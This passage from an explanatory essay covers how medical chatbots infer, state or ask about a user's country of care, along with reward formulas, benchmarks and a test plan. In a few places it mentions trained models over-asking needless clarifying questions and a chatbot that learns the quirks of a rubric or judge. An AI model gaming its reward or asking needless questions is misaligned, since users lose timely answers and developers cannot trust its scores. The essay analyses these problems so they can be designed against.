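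A user who answers "I'd rather not say" when asked which country they are treated in has still written "paracetamol", which hints at the answer, and the product may also have a location from their internet connection. If the chatbot works out the country anyway without telling them, it ignores their decision not to share it.

Asking users where they are treated is more private than inferring it if they can refuse and still get a useful answer, and if the chatbot doesn't keep the reply without permission. Otherwise, a temporary guess that the chatbot states openly may be better. For the HbA1c question, an answer that covers several health systems is more private than either, because it doesn't require knowing where the user is treated.

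### Working rules

A chatbot should infer a user's location in no more detail than the answer requires. A medical answer seldom depends on the city, and sometimes it doesn't depend on the country either. Tests of privacy attacks, however, usually reward more detailed guesses. Under the grading instructions in *GraphProfiler* (2026), for instance, a guess that gives the right country but not the city counts as "less precise".

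| Question | What the chatbot needs | What it can leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is an HbA1c of 5.8% prediabetes? | Whether the user's doctor starts the range at 5.7% or 6.0% | Exact country, town |
| Which number reaches an ambulance? | Current country | Nationality, home country |
| How many millilitres of paracetamol should I give? | The child's age and the strength on the label | Country, if the label is clear |
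| Will my plan cover another test? | The name of the plan | Income |
| Where can I get a test this week? | Town or postcode | Street address |

When a chatbot relies on a guess about the user's health system that could change the answer, it should state which system it has assumed, without volunteering sensitive conclusions drawn from the same cue. For example, it can write "If you get your care in the United States" without adding "since you have a low income". If the user asks how it made the guess, it should name the cue, because participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to see the evidence behind an inference.

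If the user declines to name a country, the chatbot should give the answers for the most likely systems, or explain how to find the right one. It shouldn't ask again or use other cues to get around the refusal. But in an emergency it should use whatever location information it has, because someone who wouldn't name their country during a chat about prediabetes still needs a working emergency number if they later get chest pain.

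By default, the chatbot should delete the guess and the cues behind it when the conversation ends. To spare users from answering the same question again, it can offer to save a statement such as "You get your care in Canada." If the user agrees, it should save the statement with the date and let them change or delete it. The company can still count how often each cue appears in each country, as long as it keeps only the totals.

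Before an assistant writes to anyone other than the user, the software should remove any health-system information the task doesn't need. *InferPriv* shows that instructing the model to be discreet isn't enough. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the memory before the model drafts a reply, and asking the user's permission if the draft could still reveal something sensitive. They haven't tested either measure, so a designer who adopts these measures should check outgoing messages for clues to the user's health system as well as direct statements about it.

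## Rewarding and testing the choice to ask

Suppose an American doctor writes a rubric for the message "My HbA1c came back at 5.8%. Is that prediabetes?" Its only criterion gives 1 point to a reply that says 5.8% is in the prediabetes range. "Yes" scores 1, and "Which country do you get your medical care in?" scores 0. A developer who trains a chatbot with this rubric as the reward will end up with one that never asks.

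A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why. The model writes several replies to the same message, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A question that earns 0 can never score above average. If four replies say "yes" and earn 1 each, while a fifth asks for the country and earns 0, the average is 0.8 and the question falls well below it. If all five replies earn 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

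Real rubrics are longer, and some give credit for questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has a criterion for asking about key missing information when a message doesn't show whether the user needs urgent care. It doesn't require questions about background when several physicians agree that no more information is necessary. But a doctor who has always worked in one health system may not notice that the message doesn't mention the user's country. A rubric written by that doctor could reward questions about symptoms but not a question about the country.

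### Setting the rewards

To make asking worthwhile, a developer can give points for a useful question and deduct points for a wrong guess. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. A right guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns −w and a useful question earns q. Guessing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)w, so asking pays when:

q > p − (1 − p)w, which is the same as p < (q + w) ÷ (1 + w)

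| Reward for a question (q) | Penalty for a wrong guess (w) | Asking pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (never) |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.95 |

With q = 0.6 and w = 2, the model does best to ask whenever it is less than about 87% sure. Raising q to 0.95 moves the threshold to about 98%, and few health messages contain enough cues for that much confidence. The model would almost always ask, even when its guess had a 97% chance of being right.

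This is the earlier decision rule in different units. A question earns 1 − q less than a right guess, and a mistake earns 1 + w less. If clinicians judge that a wrong dose is as bad as 20 unnecessary questions, and q is 0.6, then w should be 20 × 0.4 − 1, or 7. That gives the same threshold as before, 0.95.

The penalty has no effect unless some guesses in training are wrong. If the American answer is correct in every training example, a model that always outputs "yes" never loses a point, however large w is. The training set therefore needs examples in which users in different health systems send the same message but the correct answers differ.

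The mix of countries in the training data matters too, because the model will learn it as a prior. If 90% of the training users are American, "yes" is right at least 90% of the time for a message without other cues, so a model with a threshold of 87% won't ask. That habit of answering without asking would be wrong for a company whose real users are mostly British.

A question is also worth little if the model can't use the reply. Instead of choosing q by hand, a developer can let the conversation continue, score the final answer and deduct a small cost, c, for the question. If the model answers correctly with probability k once it knows the country, then:

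q = k − (1 − k)w − c

With w = 2 and c = 0.1, a model that is right 95% of the time after the reply averages 0.75 when it asks, so it should ask when p is below 0.92. If it is right only 70% of the time, it averages 0 and the threshold drops to 0.67. A model that doesn't know the Canadian range has less reason to find out whether the user is in Canada. The developer should fix that gap in the model's knowledge before trying to make it ask more.

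### A criterion for American defaults

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring what such a reward needs. They collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots and used a language model to check new replies for faults, including "US bias", which means presenting American rules or institutions as if they applied everywhere.

The judge first checks the question for cues to the country. American cues include the United States or one of its states, an American institution or government program, and a dollar amount that is clearly American. "NHS" or a currency other than the dollar points to another country. If the question has no such cue, the judge looks for American defaults in the reply, such as the FDA as the main authority, dollar amounts as general norms, or American insurance rules.

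A reply with one of these defaults fails unless it prominently says that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. Replies also pass if their content is universal, such as biology.

The exemption for labelled information is sensible, because it gives credit for stating an assumption. But a reward based on it could teach a model to add "check your local guidelines" to every answer based on American guidelines. Someone in Toronto would still not know whether an HbA1c of 5.8% counts as prediabetes there.

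Other parts of the criterion work poorly for medical questions. Its list of American programs includes Medicare, which is also the name of Australia's public insurance. If an Australian parent mentions a child's Medicare card, the judge could accept an American answer as correct.

The HbA1c message shows a larger gap. The reply "Yes, 5.8% is in the prediabetes range" would probably pass because it mentions no American institution and looks like a biological fact. "Yes, according to the American Diabetes Association" could fail because the criterion counts citing an American professional body as defaulting to American standards, unless the reply says that the standards are American. But the second reply is more useful to a Canadian, who can at least see where the range comes from.

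The criterion also checks only for American defaults. A chatbot that wrongly assumed a user in Mumbai was British would pass.

On average across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 9.13% of replies failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. All three models now have successors. Search raised the failure rate from about 10% to 21% for Claude and from about 4% to 9% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from about 14% to 9% for Gemini. Ceron and colleagues tested statistically only whether search reduced failures, so they don't report whether the increases could be due to chance.

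These rates cover all subjects. Only 760 of the questions were about health, and the researchers give no separate rate for them. The rates also include questions that have the same answer everywhere, so they could be much higher among questions where the country matters.

The judge's accuracy is a further concern. The paper reports a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75. Precision is the share of a judge's labels that match people's labels, and recall is the share of people's labels that the judge finds. Both figures combine all the criteria. For US bias alone, precision was 0.72 and recall 0.82, measured on just 31 examples. (The appendix attributes the combined figures to a different judge, but gives both judges the same scores for US bias.)

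People found this criterion hard to apply as well. Two of the researchers labelled the same replies, and their kappa for US bias was 0.279. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose only to 0.396, compared with 0.79 for all criteria together. A reward based on labels this uncertain would often push the model in the wrong direction. Narrower criteria, such as "says that the American range starts at 5.7%", should be easier to apply.

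### Rewarding the right question

Recent training methods reward questions more directly. In Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, the researchers start with ordinary exam questions and have a language model remove details that affect the answer. The same model lists what it removed, and this list becomes the rubric. A judge model then plays the user and reveals a detail only if the chatbot asks for it. The result is a benchmark called AskBench and a set of rewards for training:

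| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers while it should still be gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them in one turn | 1.0 |
| Gives the right final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

If "country of care" were the only item on the list for the HbA1c message, asking "Which country do you get your care in?" would earn 1.0, asking "How old are you?" would earn −0.8, and immediately answering "yes" would earn −2.0.

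Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. On 400 questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. However, it also asked an unnecessary question in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%.

On a separate set of tasks, the model answered every clear request directly before training, but only 62.5% of them afterwards. The published rates fit a set of eight clear tasks, so the drop may be only three tasks. A drop would still make sense, because the training conversations apparently all had something missing or wrong, so the model got no practice at answering a complete question straight away.

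Another reason for caution about the medical results is that accuracy also rose on complete questions, where better questioning can't explain the gain because nothing was missing. On complete questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, the model went from 65.3% to 93.6%, and a second trained version reached 99.2%. The training and test questions may overlap, or the judge may have been lenient.

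AskBench pays for asking about a listed detail, whether or not the reply helps. CIGAsk, the method of Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measures the help. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and checks how likely that copy thinks the correct answer is, with the user's reply and without it:

information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

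As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the user is Canadian, so the correct answer is "no", and the frozen copy gives "no" a probability of 40%. If the reply "Canada" raises this to 90%, the gain is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4), or 0.81. CIGAsk multiplies gains by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.24. Asking the user's age would leave the probability at 40%, so the reward would be zero.

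This works only if the frozen copy has learned the Canadian range. If it has learned only the American one, "Canada" won't make "no" more likely, and the right question will earn no reward.

A second reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering it directly. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering one. The developer must label each question as ambiguous or clear in advance. For health systems, the developer could label a question ambiguous if its answer differs between the systems the user could plausibly belong to.

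Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about financial tables, where the missing detail was often the year. After training, Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Before training, when a prompt gave it the choice to ask, it did so on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, so an instruction alone wasn't enough for this small model.

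Only about 16% of the questions in that collection are ambiguous, so asking for clarification on 26.0% of the clear ones produces many needless requests. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be needless. The same method did much better with another base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, roughly one in six of its requests would be needless.

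Li and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one reward missing. Without the bonus for when to ask, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the reward for information gain, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask about the user's country probably needs both kinds of reward.

In medicine, one fact may be useless until the model has another. For example, the model needs both the HbA1c result (say, 5.8%) and the country to settle the label. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who achieve something together. *ProMed* adds the facts in every possible order, records how much each one raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and averages the results for each fact.

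Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 50% with one fact or neither, and 95% with both. Whichever fact comes second gets the whole gain, ln(0.95 ÷ 0.5) = 0.64. Each fact is worth 0.32 on average over the two orders.

ProMed converts these values into weights that add up to 1, then rewards each question according to the weights of the new facts it brings out. The model first learns from the best of many simulated consultations. Reinforcement learning then gives more credit to questions that brought out more valuable facts.

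The conversion uses the softmax function, which gives every fact a positive weight, even a worthless one. If the case also included the patient's eye colour, with a Shapley value of 0, asking about it would still earn about 27% of the total weight, compared with 37% for the country. The formula also doesn't deduct anything for asking.

With Llama 3.1 8B, ProMed answered 55.60% of incomplete MedQA questions correctly. The untrained model scored 48.32% when it answered directly and 40.11% when its prompt encouraged it to ask questions. Ordinary GRPO after the same first stage scored 54.60%, so the Shapley rewards added little on this test. They added more on CMB, a set of Chinese medical exam questions, where ProMed scored 59.33% and ordinary GRPO scored 51.43%.

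The model trained on CMB also asked for clarification too often. In a non-medical test, it recognised only 34.30% of clear questions as needing no clarification, compared with 48.11% for the untrained model. Ding and colleagues consider this caution desirable when the stakes are high. Such caution may suit a long consultation, but it would annoy someone who just wants to know what 5.8% means.

### Learning when to stop

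*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recognise when a model has enough information. The researchers used simulated doctor-patient conversations about 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each question and reply, another model attempted the diagnosis several times. The researchers looked for single replies that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

They then copied the conversation up to that point and replaced only the last question and reply with a pair that left the success rate below 30%. They labeled the original "stop" and the copy "continue". Because the two are otherwise the same, the model can't learn to stop just because the conversation is long, as an ordinary fine-tuned model did.

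For the HbA1c message, two copies of a conversation could differ only in the user's last reply. The model should answer if the reply is "I get my care in Canada" and keep asking if it is "I'm 45".

The method stopped at better points than ordinary fine-tuning on 100 new diagnosis problems and, by a smaller margin, on 200 skin problems. Its training also included written explanations of each decision, but their value is less clear. The version trained without them classified 84.9% of paired conversations correctly, compared with 66.3% for the full version, though the explanations improved results on other measures.

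Liu and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for a wrong one. Stopping counted as correct if the diagnosis would succeed at least half the time. This version tended to have longer conversations. A 50% threshold would also be too low for a child's dose, which needed 95% in the earlier calculation.

None of these four methods has been tested with the health system as the missing fact. The nearest case is a sample AskBench rubric for a sick child, which lists "specific geographic origin", with Somalia as an example. Geographic origin helps with the diagnosis but doesn't establish where the child gets care. Most of the medical questions come from exams, whose candidates already know which country's rules apply, and CIGAsk used no medical questions. The results suggest that a developer could train a model to ask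 about the country, but they don't show how well it would work.

### A sample rubric for the HbA1c question

This rubric is for the question "My HbA1c came back at 5.8%. Is that prediabetes?" The grader is given the user's health system, but the model is not. The points are invented, and a clinician would need to approve them.

| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Silent inference, right for this user | 20 |
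| Stated assumption, right for this user | 19 |
| Multi-system answer with the American, Canadian and British ranges | 17 |
| Says that 5.8% is below the diabetes range, then asks for the country of care and gives the reason | 15 |
| Only asks for the country of care | 12 |
| Stated assumption, wrong for this user | 8 |
| Silent inference, wrong for this user | −4 |
| Gives the wrong range for a country it names | deduct 10 |
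| Asks for the country when the answer doesn't depend on it, or after the user has named it | deduct 8 |

A question on its own earns 8 points less than a correct silent answer, and a wrong silent answer earns 24 points less. The rubric therefore penalizes a wrong label three times as much as an unnecessary question, the same ratio as in one of the earlier examples.

If the model has learned the ranges, these points give a multi-system answer the highest expected score when the model's confidence in the user's answer is below about 82%. Stating an assumption scores highest between 82% and 92%, and silent inference scores highest above 92%. Asking deliberately never has the highest expected score for this message, because both possible answers fit in two sentences and the user may not write again.

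If the user instead asks "What should I do now?", the advice could take a paragraph per country, so the developer should give an answer covering several health systems fewer points than a partial answer with a question. For a child's dose, where a mistake is as bad as asking 20 questions, a wrong silent guess should score −140 on this scale.

The last row needs its own test messages. At 5.4%, the answer is the same for all four bodies in the first table, so a reply that asks for the user's country should lose points. Without such messages, the model would never lose points for a needless question.

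### Rewarding good guesses or good questions

A developer could reward correct guesses about the user's health system. The user would get an answer at once, which matters because many people send only one message. Most users would also never see a question, because their cues match their health system. The training results above also favor guessing, since the AskBench and ProMed methods both made models more likely to ask for clarification when a question was already clear.

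Rewarding the model for correctly guessing a user's health system would encourage it to infer as much as it can about the user. It could learn to use names, dialect and signs of migration, even when the medical answer is the same everywhere. It could also earn a high average reward while still failing migrants and travellers. A lucky guess would earn the same reward as a well-supported one.

Questions leave the decision with the user, who can correct the model or decline to answer. But a model can be rewarded for asking without helping anyone, and the calculation with q = 0.95 shows that even a small reward can be too large.

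The better design rewards a final answer that is right for this user, applies a small penalty for each question, and heavily penalises a wrong guess that the model left unstated. The model then gains reward from inferring the user's health system only when the inference improves the medical answer, and from asking only when the user's reply improves it. The model can still use a sensitive cue if it helps, so the developer has to add privacy rules separately.

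### A test plan

A high reward at the end of training doesn't show that the chatbot behaves well, because the chatbot may have learned the quirks of the rubric or the judge. The tests use messages that the chatbot didn't see in training.

| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One cue at a time | Change only the fasting glucose (5.5 or 99), the painkiller's name or the spelling of "anaemia" | A weak cue such as spelling flips the answer, or a strong one changes nothing |
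| Repeats | Run each version many times, including two separate batches of the same version | Two versions differ no more than two batches of the same one, but the developer still reports an effect |
| Cue against stated country | Add "I get my care in Toronto" to a message with American spelling and units | The reply still uses the American range |
| Travellers, migrants and carers | Use the Canadian in Tokyo, the man in Manchester and the woman asking about her father in São Paulo | One country determines every part of the answer, or the wrong person's country does |
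| Needless questions | Change 5.8% to 5.4%, or have the user name their country first | The chatbot asks as often as it did before the change |
| Use of the reply | Answer the chatbot's question with "Canada", "the United States" or "I'd rather not say" | The final answer is the same for both countries, the chatbot asks again, or a refusal ends the help |

A small number of runs can hide an effect or suggest one that isn't there. With 30 runs, a true rate of 50% could easily come out anywhere between about 32% and 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, the tester needs about 350 runs of each version. The tester should also keep the account settings and internet connection the same throughout.

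Testers should separately compare different ways of stating the country, because the prompt Wong suggests doesn't distinguish between where a patient is and where they get their care. For the Canadian in Tokyo, a tester should try "is in Japan", "gets her care in Canada" and both together. Wong also recommends trying system prompts in the user's language.

Evaluators should measure what share of the chatbot's questions are needless, using a realistic mix of messages. If few real messages depend on the country, a chatbot that asks about even a modest share of the others will ask more needless questions than useful ones, as happened with CIGAsk.

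If the chatbot fails the last test, the tester should put the country in the first message and run it again. A wrong answer on the second run means the model hasn't learned that country's range. If the answer is right, the model has learned the range but failed to use the reply.

Doctors from each health system should write or check the messages and correct answers. Bui and colleagues describe Multi-OphthaLingua, a test for which native-speaking eye specialists wrote parallel questions in seven languages and took care to keep them neutral between regions. Test writers for health-system inference need the same local knowledge, but they would use it to find questions whose answers differ between health systems.

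Simulated users need checking too. When Li and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a much smaller model, the trained chatbot asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%. In a check of eight cases, only one of the small model's replies fitted the user's intended question. A simulated Canadian who says she gets her care in Tokyo would likewise teach the chatbot that asking doesn't help.
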